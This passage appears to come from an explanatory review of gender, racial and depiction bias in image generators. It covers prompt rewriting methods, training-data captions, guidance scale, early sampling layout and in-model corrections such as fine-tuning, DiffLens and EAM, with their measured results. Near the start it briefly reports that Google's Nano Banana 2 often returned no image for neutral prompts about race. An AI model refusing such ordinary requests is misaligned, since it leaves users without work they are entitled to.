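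The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes another kind of safeguard, a monitor that checks prompts and finished images and blocks those that violate company policy. OpenAI says the safeguards for version 2.5 have the same basis. Blocking can stop an openly hateful image, but it doesn't stop the model from always making the boss a man in ordinary office scenes.

Google's image models may still be too cautious, which was the second problem Raghavan described. Dai and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2 often returned no image for neutral prompts about race, though those refusals could have a different cause.

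### When the developer's instructions add to the bias

Park and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a developer's system prompt can add gendered associations to a neutral job title. Their proposed remedy, FairPro, replaces the system prompt with instructions written for each user prompt.

FairPro first asks the model's own language component to identify stereotypes that an image generated from the user's prompt might contain. The language component then writes a new system prompt that keeps whatever the user specified and encourages variety in the rest. For "a female data engineer", the new system prompt should keep the gender fixed but allow age and ethnicity to vary. FairPro leaves the user's prompt and the image generator unchanged.

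The researchers compared FairPro with simpler changes on two open models, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. The scores below are for plain job titles and range from 0 (an even spread across groups) to 1 (the greatest possible skew).

| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (developer's system prompt) | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| System prompt removed | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instructions | 0.880 | 0.872 |
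| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt made little difference, so most of the skew must come from elsewhere in the model. Fixed fairness instructions made both models slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped, perhaps because the rewrites could vary the wrong thing. One changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which describes varied places instead of varied people.

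FairPro did best, but it left most of the skew in place. Across all the prompts, including longer ones, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816 and its age score only from 0.978 to 0.958. FairPro increased the time needed to generate an image by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5. For job-title prompts, Qwen-Image's pictures matched the prompts as well as before, while SANA1.5's matched slightly less well.

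All these scores are based on who appears in the pictures, so they don't measure depiction bias.

### Fairness instructions for two people

Asking for fairness can also reverse a bias. Wan and Chang added a version of Bansal and colleagues' phrase to the prompts in their Paired Stereotype Test, in which DALL·E 3 draws two people in contrasting roles. For high- and low-ranking roles, such as manager and assistant, the bias score fell from 19.0 to −11.1. A negative score means that the stereotype has reversed, so women had become more common among the managers than among the assistants.

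The 30-point drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The reversal is less certain, because if the researchers again used 216 images, −11.1 is only about 1.6 times the typical sampling error away from zero. The new score is also closer to zero than the original.

The same phrase undercorrected for occupations. When Wan and Chang tried it on the five most biased jobs for each gender, the score fell from 92 to 26. Some of that fall was probably regression to the mean, since jobs chosen for their extreme scores tend to look less extreme in a second test. The phrase had overcorrected in the earlier case, and its fixed wording gives no way to control how much it corrects.

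Wan and Chang's alternative, FairCritic, checks the images before changing the prompt. DALL·E 3 makes several images, and a vision-language model from OpenAI checks them for bias. If the model finds any, it writes specific advice, which the program adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The researchers ran this cycle only once, to save computing costs.

FairCritic reduced the occupation score from 47.4 to 2.0. Women's share of the people shown fell from 73% to about 53% in female-typed jobs and rose from 25% to about 51% in male-typed jobs. For high- and low-ranking roles, the score fell from 19.0 to 5.1. This is the best result from any prompt-level correction described here. It concerns which person gets which role, so FairCritic reduced a relational bias and not only a skewed headcount.

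But this result covers only one older model and one kind of bias, and the score records only whether each person looked masculine or feminine, not how they behaved. FairCritic also has to generate a set of images before correcting anything, which would be a lot of extra computation for a user who wants only one picture. Its target is an equal split, so someone who wants images to match the actual workforce would call many of the corrected pictures skewed.

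### Which stereotype should the rewrite correct?

FairCritic can detect bias in a set of images, but software that rewrites a prompt before any image exists has to predict the bias. Dai and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the neutral prompts from IMPLICIT-Bench, each paired with a known stereotype. A language model rewrote the prompts for Qwen-Image to make the pictures less stereotyped. In one condition, it received no information about the stereotype. In others, it received either the correct stereotype or the one that a search program ranked as the closest match among the benchmark's 1,831 stereotypes.

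A rewrite can lower bias simply by changing the scene, so the researchers used a score that also requires the image to match the original prompt:

S = 100 × average of Y(1 − b/5)

Here b is a judge model's rating of how stereotyped the image is, from 0 to 5, and Y is 1 if the image matches the original prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A matching image with a rating of 3 scores 40, while an image that doesn't match scores 0 whatever its rating.

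| Information given to the rewriter | Stereotype rating | Images matching the prompt | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | – |
| None | 3.01 | 76.4% | −0.8 |
| Closest match found by search | 2.85 | 77.1% | +2.9 |
| Closest match, with the correct one removed | 2.97 | 73.9% | −1.2 |
| Correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | +8.6 |

When the rewriter was not given the stereotype, the images became somewhat less stereotyped, but fewer of them matched the prompt, and the combined score fell slightly. For "A mover helping with relocation", it described a professional mover in work clothes, which doesn't affect the assumption that movers are men. When it was told that the stereotype concerned gender, it wrote "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

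The search program found the correct stereotype for only 40% of the prompts. When Dai and colleagues removed the correct stereotype from the list, as if nobody had recorded it, the benefit disappeared. For a prompt about an army commander, the correct contrast was between intimidating and kind, but the program found one between smart and scruffy clothes. A rewriter could follow that suggestion perfectly and still produce an intimidating commander. The researchers also tried changing the numbers that represent the prompt instead of its words. This gained up to 9.5 points with the correct stereotype, but no version of the method helped when the search program had to rely on stereotypes from other prompts.

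Choosing the target is therefore a large part of the problem. This may also explain why FairPro reduced skew without a list of stereotypes. FairPro's instructions tell the language model to look for stereotypes, and gender and ethnicity are fairly safe guesses for plain job titles. The stereotypes in IMPLICIT-Bench are more varied and often concern personality or appearance. Complex biases are even harder to guess, because the prompt may contain no hint that the picture will differ in who sits, who cleans or whose house is falling down.

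The score S also improves without limit as images move away from the stereotype. A model that drew every mover as a woman would score very well on S, although the same result would count as a reversed stereotype under Wan and Chang's score.

The gain of 8.6 points also depends on which model rates the images. Qwen3-VL, which scored them, had also written the new prompts. Dai and colleagues therefore had a separate model, InternVL3, rate the images for 297 of the scenes. Its ratings also showed less stereotyping after rewriting with the correct stereotype, with the average falling from 1.65 to 1.42. But S changed by −1.9 points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 1.6), compared with +6.1 when Qwen3-VL rated the same images. No method that used the correct stereotype improved S significantly in InternVL3's ratings.

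InternVL3 is probably the worse judge. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.46, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL, and it often gave the same rating to images made from opposite requests. It also rated the original images as only mildly stereotyped, so rewrites had little room to improve that rating enough to offset the images that no longer matched their prompts. By both models' ratings, a well-aimed rewrite reduces stereotyping, but the ratings differ on whether the reduction outweighs the loss in accuracy.

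## Why do changed words leave the association in place?

Rewriting a prompt changes only the text, but the picture also depends on what the model learned in training and how it turns text into an image. Researchers have proposed several causes for biases that persist after a rewrite. They have tested some by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the bias changes too, but for others they have only a correlation or a plausible argument.

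### Bias moves to what the prompt leaves open

Correcting one attribute leaves the rest of the picture to the model's defaults. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared matched prompts that differed only in their gender words and found that those words also changed the objects and layout. The generator can also change the job shown. When Chakraborty and colleagues asked for a man working as a hairdresser, the image sometimes showed him in a barbershop.

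Added details can also change the gender of the people shown. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, added clothes and objects to job prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding a scarf raised the gender skew for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, where 0 is an even split. Adding a briefcase reduced the skew for jobs the model usually depicted with women, such as secretary, so a user who adds one to make a secretary look more senior would also get more male secretaries. Added details can change the setting too. Assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among grass and trees, probably because few training pictures show pink hats in offices.

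A general request for fairness does little to change such details. When Chakraborty and colleagues added one to prompts that already named the gender and job, the role-specific gap in pose, activity and objects shrank by only 14% to 18%.

The evidence for this cause is strong because changing the prompt is an intervention and the results agree across several models. But most of the evidence concerns gender, and it doesn't explain where the defaults come from.

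### What captions leave out

People who write captions tend to mention what seems unusual to them. In the web data used to train Stable Diffusion, captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*). A model trained on such captions could learn that "mechanic" by itself means a man.

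The paradox in the title is that a model trained to fit its data should reproduce the proportions in that data, yet Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate them. Seshadri and colleagues measured the exaggeration for each of 62 jobs:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in training pictures whose captions mention the job. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A was (50 − 10) − (50 − 25) = 15 percentage points. Across all the jobs and four prompt wordings, A averaged 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

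But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Among engineers whose captions didn't state a gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts and captions that were more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
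| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that are similar and don't state a gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because some captions stated the gender. The model drew the stated gender 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. The study also left out jobs whose gender lean reversed between the training pictures and the generated ones.

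Stable Diffusion therefore mostly reproduces what it learned from captions that resemble the prompt. Users tend to type short prompts, so they still get the skew of the captions that leave gender out. This also helps explain why naming a gender usually works. The training data includes many captions with phrases like "female mechanic", but probably far fewer about poor white people.

Seshadri and colleagues changed the prompts and the comparison, but not the training data. A direct test would compare a model trained on the original captions with one trained on captions that state gender equally often for everyone. The researchers suggest rewriting captions to match how people use the models, but didn't try it.

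Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied how closely a model's gender bias follows its data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. Software found and labelled nearly 200 million people in these images. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers calculated the share of women in pictures captioned with that word. They then compared it with the share of women in images generated by Stable Diffusion.

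A straight line relating the two shares accounts for about 64% of the variation between words. The paper summarises this and similar results for CLIP as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. These are correlations, so they don't show that the data cause 60–70% of the bias. The Stable Diffusion models also learned from a larger, related collection, so the match with their actual training data might be closer.

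The same dataset links some groups to danger. The researchers searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Middle Eastern people appeared in the results about three times as often as their share of the dataset would suggest, and Black people about one and a half times as often. White people appeared 22% less often than expected. This fits the faces Bianchi and colleagues got for "a terrorist" and "a thug". But Girrbach and colleagues had too few examples of non-white people to draw a conclusion about how racial bias passes from the data to the models.

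Relational bias is harder to trace. Only 17% of the pictures with people showed both men and women, so a model has relatively few examples of a woman directing a man to learn from. Pictures of reversed roles, such as a Black doctor treating a white child, are probably rarer still, but neither study counted them.

### Text encoders that lose track of who is who

To draw a Black doctor with a white child, a model has to match each colour to the right person, which is called binding. CLIP, the encoder in early Stable Diffusion models, is poor at this. *Not Just What's There* (2026) describes CLIP's text processing as resembling a "bag of words", because it captures which words are present but little of the grammar that connects them. CLIP can therefore confuse "a Black doctor treating a white child" with "a white doctor treating a Black child", since both contain the same words.

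Midjourney's mistakes with Alenichev's prompts were mostly in the same direction, so binding errors alone can't explain them. But if its encoder has a similar weakness, it may not preserve which description belongs to which person, and the generator may then produce the arrangement most common in its training data.

Li and colleagues tested binding by editing the numbers for individual words in "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat". From the words they selected, they removed whatever pointed towards "woman":

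c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

Here c holds the numbers for a word, s holds the numbers for "woman", and ⟨c, s⟩ measures how much they point in the same direction. Editing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference, which suggests that neighbouring words carry some of the same information. Editing either whole phrase, "an assistant" or "a pink hat", produced someone who looked male. Editing both produced a hat with nobody wearing it, apparently because the model also uses the numbers for "woman" in drawing a human being.

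This intervention shows why removing an association from one word may not be enough. But the paper illustrates it with example images from one old model and doesn't give rates.

Encoders also associate traits with social groups. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) measured how closely several versions of CLIP associate photographs of men and women with a caption about criminals. According to the paper's text, replacing the English text encoder with a multilingual one raised the relative gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.88. However, the paper says elsewhere that the multilingual version used a smaller image encoder. The English version with that image encoder had a gap of 1.19, so the replacement would have reduced the gap. The study therefore doesn't show whether the new text encoder strengthened or weakened the association, and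 it didn't generate any images.

### Why "not" often fails

A user might try to exclude a stereotype, for example by asking for a street in Lagos with no poverty. CLIP handles such requests badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that models like CLIP often scored far below chance on questions about what an image doesn't contain. The paper uses the term "affirmation bias" for their tendency to ignore words such as "no". One likely reason is that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions, a figure that *Not Just What's There* cites.

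Researchers have changed the suspected cause, CLIP's weak handling of negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) describes training CLIP's text encoder further on negated captions and then putting it into existing image generators, which made them follow negated prompts better. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) also reports improvements in image generation after training on negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues improved CLIP's handling of negation without retraining it. They found a direction in its internal representations that corresponds to negation and shifted the representations along it. CLIP therefore seems to encode the word "no" but make little use of it.

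The examples in this research, such as a shirt without logos, don't involve social stereotypes. Negation also can't explain most of the failed counter-stereotype prompts, because requests such as "a white poor person" contain no negatives. It matters more for instructions about what to avoid, such as "don't show her posing".

### Guidance strengthens a lean

At each step of sampling, a diffusion model with guidance makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

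guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy image, c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at a scale of 1 the result is the model's unadjusted prediction for the prompt. Common defaults are higher, such as 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2.

In an idealised model, guidance makes each image more or less likely according to how well it fits the prompt, raised to the power w:

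p(x | c, w) ∝ p(x) p(c | x)ʷ

If all images of men fit the prompt equally well, and so do all images of women, the odds of getting a man are:

guided odds = odds with no prompt × (odds with the prompt ÷ odds with no prompt)ʷ

Suppose the prompt alone yields 80 men for every 20 women, or odds of 4 to 1, and the model without a prompt yields equal numbers of each. With a guidance scale of 4, the odds become 4⁴, or 256 to 1. Women would go from one image in five to about one in 257, although what the model learned about the job hasn't changed.

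Real samplers only approximate this ideal distribution. The formula adjusts the prediction separately at each level of noise, and the adjusted predictions don't fit together into one consistent process for removing noise, so a program that follows them from start to finish produces a somewhat different mix of images. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore say the ideal distribution holds only "locally". The network's predictions also contain errors, and some images of men fit a prompt much better than others.

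In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of guidance by generating faces for 33 jobs with three models, each at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, the share of women in a job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales of 1 and 5. This effect is substantial, but much smaller than in the idealised example.

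The guidance scale also doesn't explain most of the skew. At the most skewed setting for each job, FLUX.2's images were on average 44.3 points away from an even split. Since changing the scale moved the share by only 15.9 points, even the least skewed settings must have been at least 28 points away on average. Lowering the scale would therefore not be enough to remove the skew, and it would also make the images match their prompts less closely.

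The empty prompt is also biased. In FLUX.2, guidance tended to reduce the share of women unless that share was already above about 63%. Kim and colleagues infer that the model generates more women than men when it has no prompt. By the ideal formula, guidance could then push towards men even when a job prompt already gives mostly women. If the empty prompt gave 63% women and the job prompt gave 60%, a scale of 4 would reduce the share of women to about 51%.

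The lean of the empty prompt could explain why image models exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. Guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2% of FLUX.2's tests on mostly male jobs, but in only 39.6% of those on mostly female jobs. When the researchers shifted the numbers for the empty prompt towards "male", the gap in the effect's strength between the two groups of jobs narrowed from 8.2 to 4.7 points. The lean is therefore probably a cause of the imbalance, though not the only one.

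Guidance also affects how the model depicts people. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the gap in pose, activity and objects between women and men in the same job grew from 0.41 to 0.60 in FLUX.1-dev as the guidance scale rose from 2.5 to 5. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the gap grew only from 0.51 to 0.57 as the scale rose from 3 to 6. If a user asks for a woman engineer, stronger guidance could make the image more likely to show a woman but also make her pose more stereotyped.

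### The first steps settle the layout

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how early the layout forms by comparing images of a man and a woman in the same job, generated from the same seed. At every step, they estimated what the finished pictures would look like. In three of four generators, the difference in layout reached 80% of its final size after about 11% or 12% of the steps. In the fourth, PixArt-Σ, it took about 25%.

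They then switched the gender word partway through. One gender's prompt controlled the early steps, and the other's controlled the rest.

| Generator | Steps before the switch | Layout kept from the first gender | Images showing the second gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 20 of 50 | 81% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10 of 28 | 77% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6 of 28 | 81% | 50% |
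| PixArt-Σ | 8 of 20 | 57% | 100% |

In FLUX.1-dev, the second gender appeared in only half of the images, even though its prompt controlled 22 of the 28 steps. PixArt-Σ always switched to the second gender but kept more than half of the layout from the first prompt. The prompt changed after 21% to 40% of the steps, when most of the layout had already formed. The experiment therefore shows that features formed early tend to last, but not that the first tenth of the steps decides the person's gender.

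Timing explains why a pose is hard to correct later. If the words "woman" and "veterinarian" together lead the early steps to a figure facing the camera, the later steps will mostly add detail to that figure. Early Attribute Marginalization, a sampling method that Chakraborty and colleagues built on this finding, changes only the early steps. But timing can't create a bias by itself, because in ordinary use the prompt stays the same from the first step to the last. It also can't explain why the added request for fairness, which was there from the start, did so little.

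The same thing could happen with race and status. A prompt about a doctor and children in Africa might lead the early steps to a familiar aid-campaign layout before later steps determine each person's skin colour. The experiment did not test this because it covered only men and women working alone.

### Tuning on what people prefer

Many developers train a generator further after its main training. People choose between images made from the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The generator learns to make images that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer pictures of certain groups, this process can teach the generator to draw those groups more often.

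Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced social bias through every stage from human preferences to a video generator's output. They started with two public collections of human choices between images. Each leaned toward one gender and strongly favoured white people. Reward models trained on these choices amplified the biases. The researchers then tuned the same video generator with different reward models and compared its videos before and after. The prompts described 42 activities, such as "a person is baking cookies", with and without a named ethnic group.

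Tuning with a reward model that favoured men shifted the videos towards men, and tuning with one that favoured women shifted them towards women. Only the tuning differed, so preference tuning is one of the better-tested causes. The tuned videos also kept a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more stable from frame to frame, which improves quality but also makes any stereotype more consistent.

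The reward models scored still images, so a similar effect in image generators is likely, but the experiment used video. It mainly measured who appeared, not who was in charge or how people posed. It also didn't test whether tuning makes a model worse at following counter-stereotype prompts.

### Which failures should fade as models improve?

The failures in earlier sections probably have different mixtures of these causes. The matches below between failures and causes are inferences, because researchers have rarely tested a cause on the same prompts that produced the failure.

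| Failure | Most likely causes | Should better prompt-following help? |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney draws Black children when asked for white ones | Poor binding, rare training pictures | Yes |
| "A white poor person" has dark skin | Traits stored close to groups, rare captions | Yes, for the skin colour |
| A wealthy African man stands beside a hut | Poor binding, rare captions | Yes, if the prompt describes the house |
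| Nurses are women in every setting | Captions, guidance, possibly preference tuning | No |
| A woman veterinarian poses while a man works | Unstated details, early layout, guidance | Only if the prompt describes the activity |

Image generators should get better at drawing what the prompt clearly states. Newer text encoders capture more of the relations between words, and developers have a strong incentive to fix binding and negation errors, which spoil all kinds of pictures, including ones without people.

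Following a prompt more closely does not necessarily reduce biases in details the prompt leaves open. A model can follow every word of "a nurse in a supermarket" and still draw a woman every time. In tests by Park and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, models that followed prompts closely also tended to be more biased.

The four generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested show the same pattern for depiction bias. Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew the requested gender in 97.4% of images, while the other three always did, yet it had the smallest gap in pose, activity and objects. Four generators are too few to show that better prompt-following makes depiction bias worse, but the results do show that better prompt-following doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

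Guidance and early layout have been tested as causes only in diffusion models, so it is less clear how they apply to the newest commercial models. OpenAI has said that GPT-4o's generator instead builds its pictures piece by piece. The layout might also be fixed early in such a system, but testing this would require a version of the switching experiment designed for it.

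## Do changes inside the model work better?

If a bias comes from what the model learned and how it samples, changing the model should correct it more directly than changing the prompt. Researchers have tried this at almost every stage between the text and the finished picture. Their methods balance who appears about as well as good prompts do. When the prompt already names a person's gender, one recent method reduces bias in how that person appears much better than adding a request for fairness does. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a company can use them on its own products but its users can't.

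### Retraining towards a target mix

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, used it to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce a chosen mix of people. The model generates a batch of faces for a prompt, and a classifier estimates each person's gender and race. If eight out of ten are men and the target is an even split, the program finds which faces need the least change to reach it. Training then pushes those faces towards the other gender, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture or making a face unrealistic.

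The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They recommend changing only the text encoder. When they also changed the network that generates the image, gender skew fell further, but skin texture sometimes got worse. The classifier also labeled some faces as one gender when they still looked like the other to a person.

The target doesn't have to be an even split. In one test, Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% older people in every occupation and got 24.8% on average. A developer could also use real-world statistics as the target.

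### Editing weights and prompt embeddings

Unified Concept Editing, also from 2023, changes the weights through which a word such as "doctor" influences the image, and is designed to leave the effects of other words unchanged. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it kept the images closer to the originals than fine-tuning did, but barely reduced the skew. They were comparing it with their own method, so the result deserves some caution.

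Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, leave the weights unchanged and alter the numbers that represent each prompt. They start with example prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in which the groups' numbers differ. For a new prompt, the program removes those directions and then adds a random amount back:

E′ = PPᵀE

E″ = E′ + εδν

E is the numerical representation of the prompt, and P removes what separates the groups while keeping as much of the prompt's meaning as possible. In the second formula, ν is the direction towards one group, δ is a distance drawn at random from that group's examples, and ε sets the strength. Without this second step, the people in the images can look androgynous.

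Removing a direction can also make the bias worse. When Shen and colleagues tested debiasVL, an older method of this kind, the average share of images showing the more common gender in each occupation rose from 84% to 99%.

FairImagen still drew medieval blacksmiths as men, whereas prompts that alternated between genders produced some women. Fu and colleagues count FairImagen's result as a strength. But nothing in the method distinguishes historical facts from stereotypes. It probably kept the blacksmiths male because the association between blacksmiths and men was strong, and it could preserve a strong stereotype for the same reason.

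### Steering the image while it forms

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) works during sampling and needs no retraining. When the prompt contains an occupation on its list, it picks a gender at random and adds guidance that steers the image toward that gender. It doesn't work for occupations that aren't on the list. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, it needed three to five times as much computing as ordinary generation.

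*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffLens, a method that adjusts signals inside the network. Shi and colleagues argue that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe one layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier then helps estimate how much each feature contributes to a person's apparent gender, age or race. During generation, DiffLens turns the most influential features up or down.

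Some of the features that affected gender corresponded to obvious traits, such as short hair and a moustache, and others to a side-on pose or a lowered head. Correcting for gender could therefore also change posture, though the researchers didn't measure whether it made men's and women's poses more alike.

The table converts each study's gender score into the average share of the more common gender. The last column is CLIP's estimate of how well the images match their prompts.

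| Method and model | Before | After | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 84% | 62% | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| Unified Concept Editing, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 84% | 80% | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| FairImagen, Stable Diffusion 3 | 92% | 72% | 0.785 → 0.771 |
| DiffLens, Stable Diffusion | 90% | 53% | 0.616 → 0.609 |

Only the two methods that Shen and colleagues tested can be compared directly, because the other studies used different prompts and scales. The DiffLens figures cover only four occupations. The loss in prompt match is small for every method. FairImagen also lowered an image-quality score from 0.574 to 0.541, while DiffLens slightly improved a different image-quality score.

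DiffLens was less effective on race, where it lowered the measure of skew only from 0.558 to 0.401. The fine-tuned model in the same test scored 0.198.

Fu and colleagues also tried naming a man in half of the prompts and a woman in the other half. The more common gender then made up about 63% of the images, compared with 72% for FairImagen. With 12 images per prompt, choosing the gender at random with equal odds would give about 61%. They treat this method as an upper bound because someone has to write the prompts by hand. But a program can easily alternate two words, though it is harder to determine when it should.

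### Early Attribute Marginalization

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM) in November 2026 alongside their POSE audit. EAM is designed for cases where a user asks for a woman veterinarian and gets one who poses for the camera, which balancing genders doesn't fix. It relies on their finding that the layout forms in the first steps of sampling.

In each early step, the model makes one prediction for "a man working as a veterinarian" and another for "a woman working as a veterinarian". The program follows their average. After a chosen step K, it follows only the prompt the user asked for:

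steps 1 to K: v = ½ v(man) + ½ v(woman)

later steps: v = v(requested gender)

The average favours layouts plausible for both prompts, such as a person bending over the dog. The later steps then make that person a woman. EAM needs no training and no list of stereotypes. It adds one prediction to each early step, so generation takes about 1.2 times as much computation.

| Generator | Averaged steps | Structural gap before | After | Requested gender shown |
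|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 20 of 50 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6 of 28 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 8 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 100% |

EAM reduced the structural gap, which covers pose, gaze, activity, framing and objects, by 79% to 97%. Averaging both genders matters, because the requested gender appeared in only 76% to 82% of images when the early steps followed one fixed gender instead, and in 89% to 91% when they followed "a person".

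The headline reduction somewhat overstates the improvement, because opposite gaps cancel out in this score. For example, Fair Diffusion, given a list of the stereotypes POSE had found, reduced the structural gap in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.02, but largely by reversing the stereotypes. In one pair, the woman now mopped while the man stood idle. The total size of the gaps due to the job, regardless of direction, grew to 129% of the original. By this stricter measure, EAM removed 58% to 72% of the gaps. Some of what remains is random variation between images, and for Stable Diffusion 2.0 chance could account for all of it.

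EAM also closes the gap partly by making men less active. With EAM, the generators showed women performing a task 3.4 to 10.2 percentage points more often, and men 2.2 to 5.8 points less often. In one pair of pilots, both ended up posing. Someone who wants a picture of a woman at work may care more about whether she is shown working than about whether her activity matches a man's, and EAM improves that only modestly.

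Features that form later in sampling changed much less. The gap in expression, clothing and jewellery fell by 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%. Jewellery became slightly more common on women relative to men. EAM also changed the apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a second judge model labelled the gender of 21% of the women as unclear, up from 13%.

Like the POSE audit, the tests of EAM covered only two genders, four open generators and images of one person. EAM reduced the structural gaps as measured by each of two judge models. The formula could average more than two groups, but Chakraborty and colleagues haven't tested it on race, caste or disability. It can't be applied as it stands to generators that build a picture piece by piece, because they make no noise predictions to average.

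### Do the corrections hold up on other prompts?

Luo and colleagues used their BiasIG benchmark to compare three corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The balance score is BiasIG's implicit score, which is based on a headcount, and higher is better. A manifestation factor above 50 suggests a link between groups and favourable or unfavourable traits.

| Correction | Balance score | Manifestation factor |
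|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 64.0 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.2 | 58.3 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.4 | 57.6 |
| Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | 92.3 | 55.9 |

PreciseDebias, which rewrites the prompt automatically, gave the best balance, so changing the model itself brought no advantage on that measure. Fine-tuning reduced the manifestation factor the most. The factor would also fall if a model began to overuse one group for both favourable and unfavourable prompts, but the improved balance makes that explanation unlikely. The fine-tuned model still scored above 50, so some of the link between group and status probably remains.

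Some changes inside a model make bias worse. Luo and colleagues also tested three faster versions of SDXL, trained to imitate the original in fewer steps. These versions had balance scores between 85.8 and 87.8, below the original's 89.3.

Benchmarks test only the prompts that someone thought to include. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) looks for other ordinary prompts that bring a bias back. In its method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, a language model instructed not to mention gender writes a prompt word by word. At each word, a classifier uses the image model's internal activity to estimate which gender the prompt would produce. The search keeps wordings that sound natural and lean towards the chosen gender.

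The researchers released the first version in December 2025. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without two corrections, and the table shows the share of men in the images.

| Source of the prompts | No correction | Fine-tuning | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard job prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
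| Bias-Guided Prompt Search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The uncorrected model's 53% combines jobs it drew mostly as men with jobs it drew mostly as women. Fine-tuning balanced the images for standard prompts, which resemble the ones Shen and colleagues trained on, but the skew partly returned when the prompts were more descriptive. For the fine-tuned model, a language model given a simple instruction was almost as good as the search at finding prompts that brought the skew back, so these prompts aren't hard to find. DiffLens had overcorrected towards women, and only the search found prompts that pushed it strongly back towards men.

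Ordinary wording restored the skew. One prompt that led the fine-tuned model to draw men described a "bespectacled scientist in a modern laboratory" surrounded by complex equipment. In the uncorrected model, which linked gender to a trait as well as to a job, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

The search was less successful at finding prompts that favour women. With the prompts it found, the fine-tuned model's images showed women only 42% of the time, less often than with the standard prompts. Some of the prompts from the search are also less neutral than they should be. One describes an engineer wearing "a red dress accessorized with a pearl", which most people would read as describing a woman.

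For race, the search added little to what a language model could do alone. Black people made up 23% of the fine-tuned model's images for the standard prompts, close to the 25% expected from an even split among four categories. Their share fell to 13% with the language model's ordinary prompts. Shen and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in their own tests. Their measure of racial skew fell from 0.42 to 0.09 for prompts like those in training, but only from 0.39 to 0.30 for prompts from real web captions.

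### Correcting one attribute can shift another

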